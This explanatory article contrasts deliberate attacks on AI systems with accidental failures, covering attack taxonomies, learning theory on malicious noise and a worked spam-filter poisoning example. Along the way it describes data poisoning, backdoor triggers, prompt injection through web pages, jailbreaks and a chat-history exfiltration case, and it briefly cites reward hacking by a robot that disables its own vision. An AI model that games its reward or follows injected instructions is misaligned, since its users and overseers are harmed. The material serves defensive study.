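# Deliberate attacks on AI systems: how they differ from accidental failure, and why training data and algorithms are targets

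## What separates an attack on an AI system from an ordinary failure?

An attack on an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an action intended to make it fail, leak information or serve another purpose. An ordinary failure is wrong or harmful behaviour that nobody set out to cause, such as an error resulting from a design mistake or a gap in the system's training.

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Research on data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does, goes back to at least 2006, and the field has grown quickly since then. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, counted more than 200 papers on attacks in the previous two years. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National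 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 from 2021 to July 2024.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a catalogue of risks for auditors, classifies accidents under reliability and attacks under security because it treats quality assurance and threat modelling as separate disciplines. Quality assurance measures how often a system errs on ordinary inputs. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. An error rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to what happens when an adversary chooses the errors (theorists call such errors malicious noise).

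### How developers make a model, and where outsiders can reach it

At the core of a modern AI system is a model: a mathematical function f with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training means setting the weights. In the simplest case the developer has n examples, each an input x with a correct answer y, and a loss function ℓ that gives a number for how far the model's output falls from the correct answer. The training algorithm searches for weights θ that make the average loss small:

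minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

An attacker can target each part of the formula. Changing the pairs (x, y) poisons the data. Changing ℓ, f or the search procedure tampers with the algorithm, and overwriting θ afterwards tampers with the result of training. Once training ends, θ stays fixed until the next update, and an attacker who cannot change it can only choose the input x.

Building a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, takes more steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides the work into six stages, which different companies sometimes carry out. In the first, data collection, developers gather an immense number of examples from the internet, then clean and filter them. Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore contribute to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues add that some datasets consist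 of lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content there.

In pre-training, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The training code depends on third-party libraries, often open source, so an attacker who can change a library may be able to change the training. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant or an agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools) by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Some of that data comes from large groups of human participants, who can deliberately submit bad data. Many companies skip most of this process and start from a model that another organisation has trained. A malicious supplier can provide a model with hidden behaviour.

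During system integration, developers connect the model to filters, databases, the web and other software. Language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker can place instructions in a web page to make a model that reads it obey them instead of its user. This attack is called prompt injection. After deployment, users can send the system any input they like. If the developer releases the weights for download, users can also alter them.

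Finally, developers collect feedback and keep updating the system, so what users type may become training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite it as a case of poisoning, because it trained on past conversations and these tainted later ones.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI attack" can mean an attack that uses AI as a tool or one that targets an AI system. A fraudster who has a chatbot write malicious code is using AI to attack other people's computers, and the chatbot works as its user wishes. Public discussion of AI risk often concerns this use of AI as a tool. *International AI safety report 2026*, a summary by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts the harms in the review it summarises into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk, and gives facilitating cyberattacks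 as its example of malicious use.

One person can carry out an attack on AI and then an attack with AI. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "misuse enablement" for getting around a developer's restrictions on a generative model, usually with a carefully worded request (a "jailbreak") or by retraining the model until it stops refusing. Breaking the restrictions is the attack on AI, and the attack with AI follows if the attacker uses the unrestricted model against somebody else.

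The sequence of events can affect who is to blame. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) compare two companies under US law. The first put no safeguards on its model, and a court could find the company liable for the tangible harm the model's failure caused. The second followed best practice, but users broke through its safeguards. Their attack may break the causal link between the company and the harm, although Qi and colleagues stress that the law is unsettled.

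### Eleven attacks and six accidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard catalogued intentional and accidental failures together because they wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share one vocabulary. They define an intentional failure as one that an active adversary causes while trying to subvert the system for her own ends. They list eleven intentional failures and judge whether the attacker in each breaks a technical access rule, such as one enforced by a password or file permission.

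| Attack | What the attacker does | Example from Siva Kumar and colleagues | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | Added noise flips the reading of an X-ray from normal to abnormal | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data | Malicious records, at a rate of 8%, changed the predicted dose of the blood thinner warfarin by 75% for half of patients | No |
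| Model inversion | Recovers private features through queries | Researchers rebuilt faces well enough for workers to pick the person from a line-up with 95% accuracy | No |
| Membership inference | Learns whether a record was in the training data | Researchers predicted a patient's main medical procedure from attributes such as age, gender and hospital | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds a model from its answers | 1,150 queries, within ten minutes, recovered a credit-risk model | No |
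| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a different task | An image classifier counted squares | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Brings a misleading input into the physical world | Patterned glasses defeat face recognition | No |
| Malicious provider | Recovers a customer's training data | A provider's doctored algorithm gave back faces and texts | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | One model in a public collection did not match its published digital fingerprint, and 22 had no fingerprint | Yes |
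| Backdoor | Hides behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present | A street-sign classifier takes stop signs for speed limits when they carry a special sticker | Yes |
| Software dependencies | Exploits an ordinary bug in the surrounding software | A corrupt input causes a misclassification through the bug | Yes |

Perturbations and physical adversarial examples are forms of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input to a trained model to cause a wrong output.

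The six unintentional failures happen without an attacker. In reward hacking, a system that learns by trial and error finds a way to score well without doing what its designers meant. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that achieves a mess-free room by disabling its own vision. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, which is a harmful side effect. Distributional shift is a change between the conditions of training and those of use. In one case, two agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. Siva Kumar and colleagues use the term natural adversarial examples for inputs that fool a model though no one has altered them, and common corruption for fog, noise or changes in brightness that spoil image recognition. The sixth failure is incomplete testing, as when developers prepare for a sophisticated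 attack on a stop sign but not for the wind blowing it down.

Noise in an X-ray is a perturbation attack if an attacker added it, but common corruption, an accidental failure, if it came from a bad sensor. The image itself may not show which one it is.

The catalogue's examples of unintentional failure are better than its definition. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". That fits the robot and the vase, since the robot did exactly what it was rewarded for, but not a classifier that misreads a photograph in fog, because its output is incorrect. Defining unintentional failure by the absence of intent covers both cases.

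The work led Microsoft to give its engineers a threat model to consult before they put a machine-learning system into production. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company joined the research organisation MITRE and eleven others in 2020 to codify the catalogue's security failures in a matrix that became MITRE ATLAS. The 2025 whitepaper extended the approach to agents and kept safety and security failures in one taxonomy. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised that taxonomy in June 2026.

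### What an attack compromises, and how NIST sorts attacks

Information security traditionally rests on three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Siva Kumar and colleagues adapt them to machine learning. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model. Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system. Availability means that authorised parties can access the system.

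An attack can compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity. As an example of lost confidentiality, Qi and colleagues report a prompt injection that made Amazon's business assistant Q produce a web link; clicking it would have sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server. An attacker can damage availability with a flood of dummy requests, or with inputs that make the model use as much energy and time as possible. Qi and colleagues divide integrity into two kinds. System integrity means that the system performs its intended function free from unauthorised manipulation. Data integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority, and they count the weights, code, libraries and configuration files as data.

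Poisoning can serve more than one of the three goals. An attacker who poisons training data to produce particular wrong answers damages integrity, while one who corrupts the data so heavily that the model becomes useless attacks availability. A classification of attacks therefore has to record both the method and the goal.

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI systems, which classify things or estimate quantities, from generative ones, which produce text, images and other content. Within each group, they sort attacks by four criteria that together form a threat model.

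- **Stage.** The attacker strikes during training or after deployment.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants to break availability, integrity or privacy (their broader word for confidentiality). For generative systems they add misuse enablement.
- **Capability.** The attacker may control training data, model weights, source code or the inputs to the finished model, or may only be able to send queries. With generative systems, control over documents that the model will read also counts.
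- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker something in between.

White-box assumptions are strong, and researchers make them mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that every customer uses.

Under this scheme, the street-sign backdoor is a training-stage attack whose goal is an integrity violation. The attacker needs control over some of the training data, to make the model associate the sticker with a speed limit, and over the later input, to put the sticker on a real sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature on predictive systems that require both. Control of the source code can replace control of the training data, particularly where the owner has outsourced the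 training. An evasion attack on the same sign would need no access to training.

By design, this taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It is therefore of little help with an incident whose cause is still unknown, because its categories apply only once someone has decided that there was an attacker.

### Safety, security and intent

Many writers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against attackers. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines the two terms formally. It calls an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. A secure system stays resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and so preserves its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under the paper's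 definition, a security problem requires three elements: a valuable asset, a vulnerability, and an adversary who intends to exploit that vulnerability.

A simple message exchange illustrates the difference between an attack and an ordinary failure. Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message using a public formula. Bob receives m′, computes CRC(m′) and compares it with S. If noise on the line has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve intercepts the message, she can replace it with her own m′ and send it with a matching CRC(m′). Bob's check then passes, because the checksum protects against noise but not against someone who can recompute it. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key k, S = MAC(m, k), which Eve cannot compute without k.

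Lin and colleagues count a self-driving car's failure to see properly in a sudden downpour as a safety matter, and false GPS signals from a hacker as a security matter. They also allow that one can lead to the other, as when an attacker takes over a car and crashes it. The definition of safety is loose in that case, because the maker and the passenger did not intend the crash but the attacker did. "Unintended" separates accidents from attacks only if it means that nobody intended the harm.

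Qi and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by what needs protection. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, while security work protects the system from malicious people. If someone poisons a medical model and it then injures a patient, the poisoning is a security failure and the injury is a safety failure. They also document little agreement on how the terms relate. Some researchers place security problems inside AI safety, and others treat safety as a part of security. The *International AI Safety Report* has used "safety" broadly, to include malicious use, while a safety programme at the US National Science Foundation expressly excluded research on defending learning systems against adversaries. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security.

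This disagreement over terms can have practical consequences. Qi and colleagues imagine academics calling for "AI safety" rules, assuming they cover attackers, while officials using the narrow meaning write rules that leave attackers out. Developers can overlook security in a similar way. Qi and colleagues found 299 occurrences of "safety" and five of "security" in Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model, and none of the five concerned the security of the AI itself. Both ways of drawing the line are useful, but only intent separates attacks from accidents, because either can injure the same patient.

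### Does an attack need a break-in?

The last column of the table above is hard to reconcile with Siva Kumar and colleagues' own definition of integrity. They define integrity as modification only by authorised parties, and they say that poisoning compromises it. But they also say that the poisoner breaks no access rule, and even write of an "authorized attacker". To corrupt Tay, for example, a person needed only a Twitter account. If the attacker was authorised, then only authorised parties modified the system, and by this definition its integrity was intact.

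Authorisation does not distinguish the hostile users who modified Tay from the friendly ones. Twitter users had permission to send Tay messages, but nobody had given them permission to decide how it would talk to other people. If these are treated as separate permissions, a hostile user's message was authorised and the resulting modification was not, so both entries in the catalogue can be correct. But Tay was designed to learn from its conversations, so friendly users also modified it, through the same channel and with the same permission.

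"Improper" is a better word than "unauthorised" for describing an attack, because it covers a person who has every right to submit data and submits lies. NIST's glossary entry for *integrity* collects more than twenty definitions from government documents. Many of them depend on whether somebody altered data in an unauthorised manner, but the most widely repeated one, which comes from US federal law, refers to guarding against "improper" modification or destruction. In the text that NIST reproduces, the statute says that information security protects systems from unauthorised acts in order to provide integrity, and it defines integrity as guarding against improper ones. The drawback of "improper" is that a permission log can show whether an act was authorised but not whether it was proper.

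Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation without mentioning permission. They describe it as deliberate interference that forces a system to misperform and produce what the adversary wants. Their definition requires intent because it describes an attack, but integrity can also be lost without one. One of the older definitions in NIST's glossary includes accidental alteration, so under that definition a failing disk can destroy a dataset's integrity.

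A cyberattack does not require a break-in. NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Attack* gives four definitions. Only one mentions unauthorised access, and it also covers attempts to compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality. The broadest covers any malicious activity that attempts to disrupt, degrade or destroy information or the systems that hold it. Poisoning a model through an ordinary user account meets that definition.

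Whether the same person has committed a crime is a separate question. Siva Kumar and colleagues regard tampering with models in a public repository as a technical violation, but they leave open whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers even that. The glossary's broadest definition does require malice, which is not always clear-cut. Qi and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay as a grey area, because casual users may bait a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

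### One road sign, two causes

Suppose a car uses a camera and a model to read road signs. A stop sign at a junction has a small sticker on it. The model classifies the sign as a speed limit, and the car doesn't stop.

In one version of the story, the developers trained the model on many photographs of clean signs and hardly any of signs with stickers, graffiti or snow. They tested it on more clean signs and it passed. A resident put up the sticker to advertise a concert, and nobody wanted the car to miss the sign. Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue covers this failure under distributional shift and incomplete testing.

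In the other version, the developers paid an outside firm to train the model. Somebody at the firm slipped altered photographs into the training data so that the model would learn to read a stop sign with this particular sticker as a speed limit. The model passed the developers' tests because a backdoored model performs well on most inputs, including those the customer holds back for checking. The same person then put the sticker on the stop sign at the junction. Siva Kumar and colleagues' catalogue includes a classifier of US street signs that behaves this way, which researchers built to demonstrate the danger.

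A witness on the pavement would describe the same event in both versions. The car's log would also contain the same entry, with a speed limit reported while a stop sign was in view.

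## Why does a chosen error do more harm than a random one?

*Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) contrasts Murphy's computer, which suffers from chance faults, with Satan's computer, which a hostile opponent controls and which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will. In his 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook, *Security Engineering*, Schneier wrote that while reliable software has to survive random errors, secure software has to survive an intelligent adversary who tries to make it fail in the worst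 way at the worst time, "again and again".

A measured failure rate can mislead because an attacker can repeat a failure. Suppose a car's model misreads one road sign in 10,000. If the errors fall by chance, a car that passes 10,000 signs will misread about one. But an attacker who finds a sign that the model misreads can put copies of it at every junction on the car's route. The car will misread all of them, even though the model has not changed and its error rate on ordinary signs is still one in 10,000.

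In *A Brief Introduction to Information Security*, Böhme and Moore (2013) explain that engineers can model accidents with probability theory, using historical data such as measurements of how a material behaves under stress. An average failure rate is often all they need. But an attacker can anticipate any simple probabilistic rule and adapt to it, as Eve did to Alice's checksum, so past accidents are poor evidence of what an attacker will do next. Böhme and Moore consider game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, a better model. In practice, they write, security engineers usually take the simpler approach of imagining an adversary with extraordinary abilities and asking whether the defence would hold.

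Since the 1980s, machine learning theorists have studied adversaries who choose the errors in training data. Their results let us directly compare the harm done by random and chosen errors when the share of bad training examples is the same.

### Random noise and malicious noise

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, surveys what has grown out of it. A learner receives examples that come independently from some unknown probability distribution. Each consists of an input x and a label, 0 or 1, which an unknown rule c assigns. The learner knows only that c belongs to a certain class of rules. From the examples it produces a hypothesis h, whose error is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh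 input from the same distribution:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)]

The learner succeeds if, with high probability, its error is no more than a chosen target ε. This must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution.

In the basic framework, all the labels are correct. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird added random classification noise, which flips each label with probability η, regardless of the example. In the malicious noise model, which Valiant himself added in 1985, an adversary may, with probability η, replace each example with any input and any label. The adversary knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The expected share of bad examples is η in both models.

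A learner can cope with random noise at any rate below one half, because the flips weaken the evidence without reversing it. Take some group of inputs, and let P be the share of them whose true label is 1. After the flips, the share that carries the label 1 is

P′ = (1 − η)P + η(1 − P) = η + (1 − 2η)P

A learner who knows η can solve this for P. *Learning in the Presence of Noise*, a textbook chapter, builds a general method on this idea and extends it to cases where η is unknown. At η = ½ the term in P vanishes, because each label is as likely to be wrong as right. When η is just below ½, the learner can still recover the information but needs more examples, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². At a noise rate of 40%, it needs about 25 times as many as with clean labels.

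When label errors are random, more data makes a false majority less likely. If each label has a 40% chance of being false, ten labels for the same input will have a false majority about 17% of the time and tie another 20% of the time. With 1,000 labels, about 600 will be true and 400 false, and the chance of a false majority is less than one in a billion.

There are two qualifications. First, the learner has to work from large samples. The textbook chapter describes a simple algorithm that permanently deletes part of its hypothesis based on a single example, so one wrong label can ruin it. Second, even with enough data, the computation may not be feasible. One task in Servedio's survey is to learn a parity function, which indicates whether the bits in some hidden set of positions add up to an even or an odd number. This is easy with clean labels, but when Servedio wrote in November 2025,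 nobody knew an efficient method for noisy ones.

### The Kearns and Li bound

Malicious noise has a much lower limit. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that if

η ≥ ε/(1 + ε)

then no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below ε. The result holds for any amount of data and any amount of computing power, and for almost every class of rules that anyone would want to learn.

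The proof sets up two situations that look identical to the learner. In a simplified version, rules A and B agree on every input except x\*, which comes up with probability ε. Rule A labels it 1 and rule B labels it 0.

Suppose A is the true rule. An example escapes the adversary with probability 1 − η, and it is then x\* with probability ε, so honest copies of x\* with the label 1 make up (1 − η)ε of the data. The adversary uses every opportunity to insert x\* with the label 0, and these copies make up η of the data. The two labels are equally common when

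η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε)

If B is the true rule, the adversary inserts x\* with the label 1 instead. The learner then receives exactly the same mixture, so it cannot tell from the data which rule is true. Whichever label it chooses for x\* is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule its error is ε. Collecting more data only adds equal numbers of both labels. An adversary with a higher η can produce the same tie by leaving some examples alone.

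For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. If the adversary controls 1,000 of 21,000 examples, or one in 21, the other 20,000 are honest. Of those, 5%, or 1,000, are true copies of x\*, so the adversary's 1,000 false copies produce the tie.

If labels are instead flipped at random at the same rate, there are again about 1,000 bad examples, but they are scattered over all the inputs. About 1,050 of the 21,000 examples are copies of x\*, and about 50 of those have the wrong label, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones there by about 1,000 to 50. Random flips would have to affect half of the whole dataset, or 10,500 examples, to produce a tie at x\*, while the adversary needs only 1,000.

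The gap widens as the target error gets smaller. For a target error of 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. In a dataset of 10,100 examples, 100 chosen examples are enough to make false labels on x\* tie with true ones. Random flips at the same rate would put only about one false label on x\* against 100 true ones.

So the harm comes from concentrating the errors, which chance can occasionally do too. Kearns and Li show this for a learner that is meant to see only positive examples, those with the label 1, but receives some negative ones by mistake. If nearly all naturally occurring negative examples are the same input, the random mistakes concentrate on that input, and the limit is again ε/(1 + ε). An adversary can concentrate the errors deliberately, without needing such an unlucky distribution.

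Kearns and Li also found that, for a finite class of rules, a learner that picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample will have an error below ε as long as the noise rate η is less than ε/4. A small amount of malicious noise therefore does limited damage, roughly in proportion to its share of the data. But finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computation. Their general method for efficient algorithms tolerates a noise rate of only about log(s)/s, where s is the number of examples the algorithm would need without noise. For s = 10,000, that is on the order of 0.1%.

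### Where the theory stands

The bound assumes the learner must give a fixed answer for each input. If it may answer at random, it can toss a coin at x\* and be right half the time under either rule. The adversary must then create a tie over twice as large a share of the inputs to do the same harm. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed that the limit for such learners is 2ε/(1 + 2ε), about 9.1% for a target error of 5%. Servedio's survey gives the bound in this looser form.

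They left open whether a learner could reach that limit with a reasonable amount of data. In April 2026, Blanc proved in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that it can. The lowest achievable error under malicious noise is ½ · η/(1 − η), half the lowest error a learner with fixed answers can achieve. Blanc also showed that the advantage of random answers depends on inputs like x\*, which appear many times in the data. Where no single input is common, a learner with fixed answers can do about as well by answering one way on half of the disputed inputs and the other way on the rest. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the lower figure is probably more relevant to them.

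Under malicious noise, chance determines which examples the adversary may replace. In a harsher model, called nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt. Each corruption can count twice, since it removes a true label from the disputed region and adds a false one. The table shows what Blanc's results and the earlier ones mean for an adversary who controls 5% of the data.

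| What the adversary can do | Lowest error with fixed answers | Lowest error with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a random 5% of examples (malicious noise) | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Replace any 5% (nasty noise), learner does not know the distribution of inputs | 10% | 7.5% |
| Replace any 5%, learner knows the distribution of inputs | 10% | 5% |
| Change only the labels on any 5% | 10% | 5% |

The learner needs only a large sample of unlabeled inputs to learn the distribution, provided that the adversary has not tampered with them. Trustworthy inputs are therefore of some use even when the labels are suspect. But in every row of the table, the lowest achievable error is proportional, or nearly so, to the adversary's share, and more data will not reduce it further.

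In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker's freedom to choose which examples to corrupt affects algorithms that must run in a practical amount of time. If the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, though with a larger error. Blanc's later paper shows that this increase is unavoidable. If the algorithm is built for one particular distribution, the gap between the noise rates it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. Blanc and colleagues constructed classes of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a tenth, or a thousandth, of the rate.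 Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist.

Attackers who poison training data through the web may have to publish their material before anyone assembles the dataset. Blanc and colleagues report a recent proof that an adversary who sees the data first is no harder to handle than one who must commit to a plan knowing only the data's distribution. Keeping the exact dataset secret therefore offers less protection than it might seem.

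### Neural networks and random errors in training

The theorems about malicious noise concern the worst case over all distributions and were not written with neural networks in mind. Experiments nevertheless show that neural networks also tolerate random errors, sometimes surprisingly well.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image classifiers on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. For each correctly labelled image, they added copies with random labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network still reached over 90% accuracy with 100 random labels for every clean one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels per clean one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time with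 five random labels per clean one.

The MNIST result holds because the correct label is still the most common one. Out of 101 labels for an image of a seven, about 11 say "seven" and about ten say each of the other digits. That lead is small, but it appears on every image, while the errors roughly cancel out during training. Rolnick and colleagues then skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Performance held up until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

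Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved the threshold in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). When errors are spread evenly among K categories, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, as long as the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K. For ten digits the threshold is 90%, and about 89% of the labels were wrong in the noisiest MNIST test.

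Rolnick and colleagues state that they assume no adversary. An attacker would use the same false label each time instead of spreading the false labels over nine digits. Two copies of a seven labeled "one" would override the single clean copy, whereas 100 randomly labeled copies did not.

Language models also tolerate a lot of random noise. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with random tokens (words and word fragments). The models had 124 million weights, the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. When gibberish made up 5% of the data, loss on clean text rose by 0.2%, and at 20% it rose by about 1%. Their explanation is that real text rarely begins like gibberish, so what a model learns about continuing gibberish has little effect on how it continues a normal sentence.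 An attacker would write text that resembles what users will later type, so these percentages are little help in estimating how few poisoned documents would be enough.

One of their variations suggests that even accidental noise does more harm when it has a pattern. They drew the random tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary instead of the whole of it. At 5%, this noise raised the loss on clean text by less than evenly spread noise did. But a simple linear classifier trained on the model's internal features averaged 69.8% accuracy over four text-classification tests, against 71.2% when the model was trained on clean text. Evenly spread noise barely changed that accuracy, even at 20%. The drop disappeared when they used a small neural network as the classifier, so the evidence is slight. Still, it shows that loss, the usual measure of training progress, can miss a harmful kind of noise.

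### Random and worst-case changes to an input

The gap between chance and choice also exists after training, when an attacker can alter only the input. Here it depends on geometry. An image with d numbers in it is a point in d-dimensional space, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each answer. Let r be the distance from the image to the nearest boundary, and suppose that the boundary is flat. An attacker who knows where it is moves the image straight towards it and changes the answer with a change of size r. Random noise moves the image in a random direction. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of such a movement goes towards the boundary, so the noise has to be about √d times as large:

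size of random noise needed ≈ √d × r

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the factor is about 55. For one of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388. The attacker's advantage over chance therefore grows with the number of pixels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave an example of a linear classifier for which the distance r stayed the same as the dimension grew. At 2,500 dimensions, the classifier was at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to a chosen change. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the √d rule to boundaries with small curvature.

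Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the effects of chosen and random changes on trained networks. They looked for a small chosen change that would make the network misclassify an image. When they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes to the same image, up to ten times as large, and counted the images for which at least one random change altered the network's answer.

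| Test images | Numbers per image | Images vulnerable to a chosen change | Of those, images that any of 2,000 random changes also flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 97.1% | 1.4% |

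The first three rows are medians over tasks with only two categories, while the ImageNet networks chose among 1,000, so the rows differ in more than dimension. Still, random noise was far less effective on the largest images. It was also ineffective on small images when it was less extreme. Random changes up to twice the size of the chosen one changed the classification of only 0.36% of the vulnerable traffic signs.

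Sutton and colleagues also proved that the chance of crossing a flat boundary with random noise of a given size shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. If the noise has size up to s, the chance for a single try is at most

½(1 − r²/s²)^(d/2)

With s ten times r and the dimension of CIFAR-10, the formula gives about one in ten million, so even 2,000 tries should flip only about 0.02% of images, but the experiment found 40.6%. Real boundaries curve, and the search for a chosen change probably did not always find the smallest one, so the random noise was probably larger relative to the smallest change than it appears. The formula therefore exaggerates the gap for real networks, though the gap does exist. A developer who tested the ImageNet networks only with random noise would conclude that they were stable, even though nearly every image was close to a misclassification.

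### What the worst case assumes about the attacker

Real attackers rarely know as much as the white-box attacker that worst-case theory assumes. Kearns and Li's adversary knows the true rule and can see the learner's internal state. Someone who plants false pages on the web may know neither, and may not know which inputs are in dispute.

An attacker with only partial control over an image can still need a much smaller change than random noise would. Fawzi and colleagues considered an attacker who can change an image only within m randomly chosen dimensions out of d, but can find the best change within them. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the smallest possible one. With 1% of the dimensions, that is ten times the smallest possible change, compared with 388 times for random noise on a large photograph. In a detailed image, even the tenfold change may be too small for a person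 to notice.

The theory also assumes that the adversary already controls a share of the data, and doesn't explain how anyone would obtain it. Ru and colleagues trained their small models on eight billion tokens. The 4.8% share that defeats a target error of 5% would be about 380 million tokens, and the attacker would have to write them, publish them and get them past the developers' filters.

The theory can overstate what an attacker must do, because it measures success by the average error over natural inputs, which an attacker may not care about. Suppose one road-sign photograph in a million shows a stop sign with a particular sticker. A model that misreads all such signs and nothing else has an error of 0.0001%, which would meet almost any target for average error. The attacker can create a tie on those signs alone by matching only the honest photographs of them, about one in every million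 examples. The attacker can then put the sticker on a real sign, so its natural rarity offers no protection. A real network may need more than a few examples to learn the association, and only experiments can show how many.

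## How does altered training data change what a model does?

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A spam filter might contain the line "block any message that scores above 5", and anyone with access to the code can check whether somebody has changed the 5 to a 6. In a filter that learns from data, the training algorithm calculates that number from messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. The developers may have described what they want the filter to do, but training doesn't use that description. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance issued with agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, notes that models "learn their decision logic from data". Changing the data can therefore change how the model decides.

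### A filter that learns its threshold

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score, for instance by counting words that are common in spam. It sets its threshold midway between the average score of the legitimate messages and the average score of the spam in its training data. If the data contain 100 legitimate messages averaging 2 and 100 spam messages averaging 8, the threshold is (2 + 8)/2 = 5.

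An attacker adds 20 messages that score 20 and are labeled "legitimate". The average for legitimate messages rises to (100 × 2 + 20 × 20)/120 = 5, and the threshold rises to (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. Spam that scores between 5 and 6.5 now gets through, although the code is the same and all 200 original messages are still in the data.

Compare an accident of the same size. Twenty more spam messages arrive, all typical ones that score 8, and a tired employee labels them legitimate. The legitimate average rises to (100 × 2 + 20 × 8)/120 = 3, and the threshold rises only to 5.5. In general, m false messages with a score of v move the threshold by

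½ × m/(100 + m) × (v − 2)

Carelessness can increase the number of mislabeled messages, m, but an attacker also chooses their score, v. Moving the threshold to 6.5 would take 100 typical spam messages with the wrong label. If the filter doesn't limit scores, an attacker can move the threshold that far with one message that scores 305. If the filter caps scores at 10, the attacker's 20 messages move it only to about 5.7.

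### How one example moves the weights

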